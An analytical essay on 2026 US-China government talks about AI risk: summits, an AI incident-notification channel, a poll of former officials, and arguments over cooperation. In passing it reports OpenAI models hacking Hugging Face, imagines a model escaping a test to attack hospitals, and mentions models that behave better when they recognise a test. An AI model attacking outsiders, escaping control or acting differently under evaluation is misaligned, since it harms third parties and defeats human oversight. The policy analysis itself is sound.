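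Bessent also had a more direct source of alarm. The Los Angeles Times reported that he became worried after meeting the heads of America's largest banks to discuss the banks' vulnerabilities. It isn't clear whether senior officials in either country changed their minds before or after 17 April. The London statement was probably a parallel response to the same event. It may have helped reassure Chinese officials that their own experts shared the concern, but there is no public evidence that it did.

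There is slightly better evidence for another of the scientists' projects, Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Just before the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report to argue that AI risks had become a global problem, although it gave Mythos as an example.

Other events in the summer of 2026 kept AI on the leaders' agenda. OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face, giving officials a real example of an AI system attacking outsiders. By September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

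The two leaders were also bargaining over much else. When Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, they mainly discussed trade. The official Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end. China also badly wanted looser controls on chips. A promise to keep talking about AI could make a summit look productive without either leader conceding anything on these harder subjects.

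The opening in 2026 had at least three likely causes besides unofficial talks: a leap in AI's hacking ability, a series of public incidents, and two presidents who needed results from their summits. The first is the most convincing, because the American government had been indifferent for more than a year and changed its attitude within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

### From New York to Shenzhen

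In New York, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xiao Qian, who leads the Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, had made a similar proposal on 12 May, calling for ways to communicate about AI incidents, along with technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises. But American officials were already considering an emergency channel that week, and according to the Los Angeles Times, Xi had seemed interested in one as early as 2023. The idea was by then too common for the similarity to show that Xiao influenced Bessent's proposal.

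American companies are another possible source. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for a global alert system. That was three days after the New York meeting, but the leading companies already had easier access to Bessent than any group of scientists did. He had been working with them for months and had called them "very good partners".

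The American government's public position remained confusing. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control". Roytburg points out that Bengio and others had used very similar words at the Security Council the day before. But Xi had already used the phrase in July, and Chinese officials had used it since 2021, so he did not get it from them.

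The White House published the results the next day, and the Chinese government followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions. Both include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said it would be in November. Chinese officials also reported that Xi had proposed joint efforts to prevent misuse, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

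An incident channel needs rules that neither government has published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on 17 November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes from a test and starts attacking American hospitals. China's warning may come too late if it waits until it understands what happened, but warning at once may mean admitting responsibility for something it cannot yet explain, to a government that might suspect a deliberate attack. Unofficial groups have practised handling this sort of problem, as in the Thailand group's exercise about a faulty weapon, so they could help officials write the rules.

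Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They also discussed about $60 billion in tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American farm products and an extension of their trade truce. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting.

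Bessent made the most ambitious claim about Shenzhen, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go far beyond the Lima statement, since it would cover drones and the choice of targets as well as nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement after the talks contained such an agreement. In China's account, as Catherine Thorbecke described it in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI under human control, which is a much more general aim. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

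If Bessent is right, the presidents have again affirmed something the Brookings–Tsinghua participants agreed on years earlier, this time about human oversight of AI weapons. The match would be more impressive if both governments had put the commitment in writing. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that one switched the system on.

### What former officials think is feasible

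Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled two groups before the September summit and published the results in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people who work on AI safety or take part in unofficial dialogues about it. Kimmel asked them to give each of twelve possible subjects for official AI talks two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how likely the talks were to make progress and one for how far that progress would reduce serious risks.

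Both groups thought cooperation was valuable but differed, mainly over whether it was feasible. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

With groups this small, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 would move the group's average by about 0.3. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals, and included no Chinese officials. The poll is therefore weak evidence about what officials in general believe. But the direction of the difference is believable, because people who choose to spend time on unofficial talks probably expect them to lead somewhere, while the diplomats had seen many official dialogues fail. The diplomats'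 pessimism could be out of date if the cyber threat has made governments more willing to cooperate.

Four subjects ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility with value: AI that helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The first three are close to what the scientists discussed in London. This suggests the scientists had chosen subjects on which governments might make progress, even if they had not persuaded governments to take them up.

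Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue sound less optimistic than Kimmel's second group. Edelman says that mutual interest, not trust, has kept their talks going. Hass adds that progress is "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and occasional sudden advances. Although the participants could have taken credit for the nuclear statement, Edelman claims only that track two might give officials better ideas than they would otherwise have, because they have no time to discuss one problem for a hundred hours.

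### Who would carry out an agreement

Even governments that want to cooperate may not have the right people to do it. Asia Society's analysts describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where most of the people who know how to test advanced models have no power to make decisions, and the officials who do have it lack that knowledge.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models for the government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. The White House removed the center's new head in April 2026, after four days in the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological dangers. Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has a small AI staff and no long record in the field.

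China has several powerful regulators but no single body that specialises in judging the risks of advanced models. The foreign ministry can discuss general principles with Americans, but lacks the rank to give orders to the ministries that oversee industry and the internet. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of institutions that does no testing of its own. An American official who wanted to compare test results might not know which Chinese institution to contact.

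The scientists could help an official channel in ways that have little to do with their statements. Asia Society's analysts name Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the people most likely to supply the expertise and trust it will need, although none of them has authority to negotiate. The analysts also say US officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. So the contacts Western scientists made through IDAIS may be of little use to the American government unless it asks for them.

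The gap also helps explain why nothing came of the Geneva meeting. After two leaders order their officials to talk, somebody has to prepare the next meeting, and the American officials who ran the first one left government when Biden did.

### Arguments over the official talks

Some doubt that China would keep an agreement. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and feared that talks would lead to the theft of American technology. Kimmel cites a precedent from 2015, when Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets. The agreement did not last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended.

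Others fear that China would use the talks to gain time. China could emphasise how far behind it is, as it did in earlier trade negotiations, and ask for concessions while its companies catch up. It might also agree to wording that it interprets differently from the US. For example, when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may partly mean technology that does not depend on foreigners.

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for a different reason. He told a Brookings audience in October that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He prefers to start with standards and guidelines.

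Many supporters have also given up on a grand bargain. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accept that neither country is ready to slow down, but think the two still have plenty to discuss. Sheehan has suggested "parallel" action, in which each government improves its own safety practices and tells the other what it has learned, without making its actions depend on the other's. For example, they could compare ways of testing a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. The Carnegie Endowment also recommends starting with tests for extreme risks.

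Parallel action avoids the main objection about trust, since a better test helps the country that uses it even if its rival cheats. It also makes acknowledgment less important because, unlike in the assurance game, a government that adopts a test for its own benefit doesn't need to know that its rival will take care too. But parallel action may not be enough for the hardest decisions, such as delaying a powerful model, because then a government has to worry about what its rival will do.

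In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former officials' more self-interested argument that talks would teach Washington about China's progress and weaknesses. China could learn the same things about the United States. On balance, the sceptics have a good case against binding promises that nobody can check, but a weaker one against exchanging warnings and test methods, as long as officials keep chips and access to the best models off the agenda.

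### How far the transfer has gone

By December 2026 the two governments had a joint statement on nuclear weapons, an agreement to hold regular talks and a plan for an incident channel. Unofficial talks may have made the nuclear statement easier to agree on, and they had prepared some of the subjects that officials took up in 2026. There is little evidence that they led to the official talks.

The last step, a change in conduct, would require more than another meeting. If both countries already kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons, neither had to change anything after Lima. A channel can also exist for years and still fail in a crisis. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an emergency telephone line that the two countries had set up, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Good evidence of a change in conduct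 would be one government warning the other about a dangerous AI incident before journalists find out, and the other government acting on the warning.
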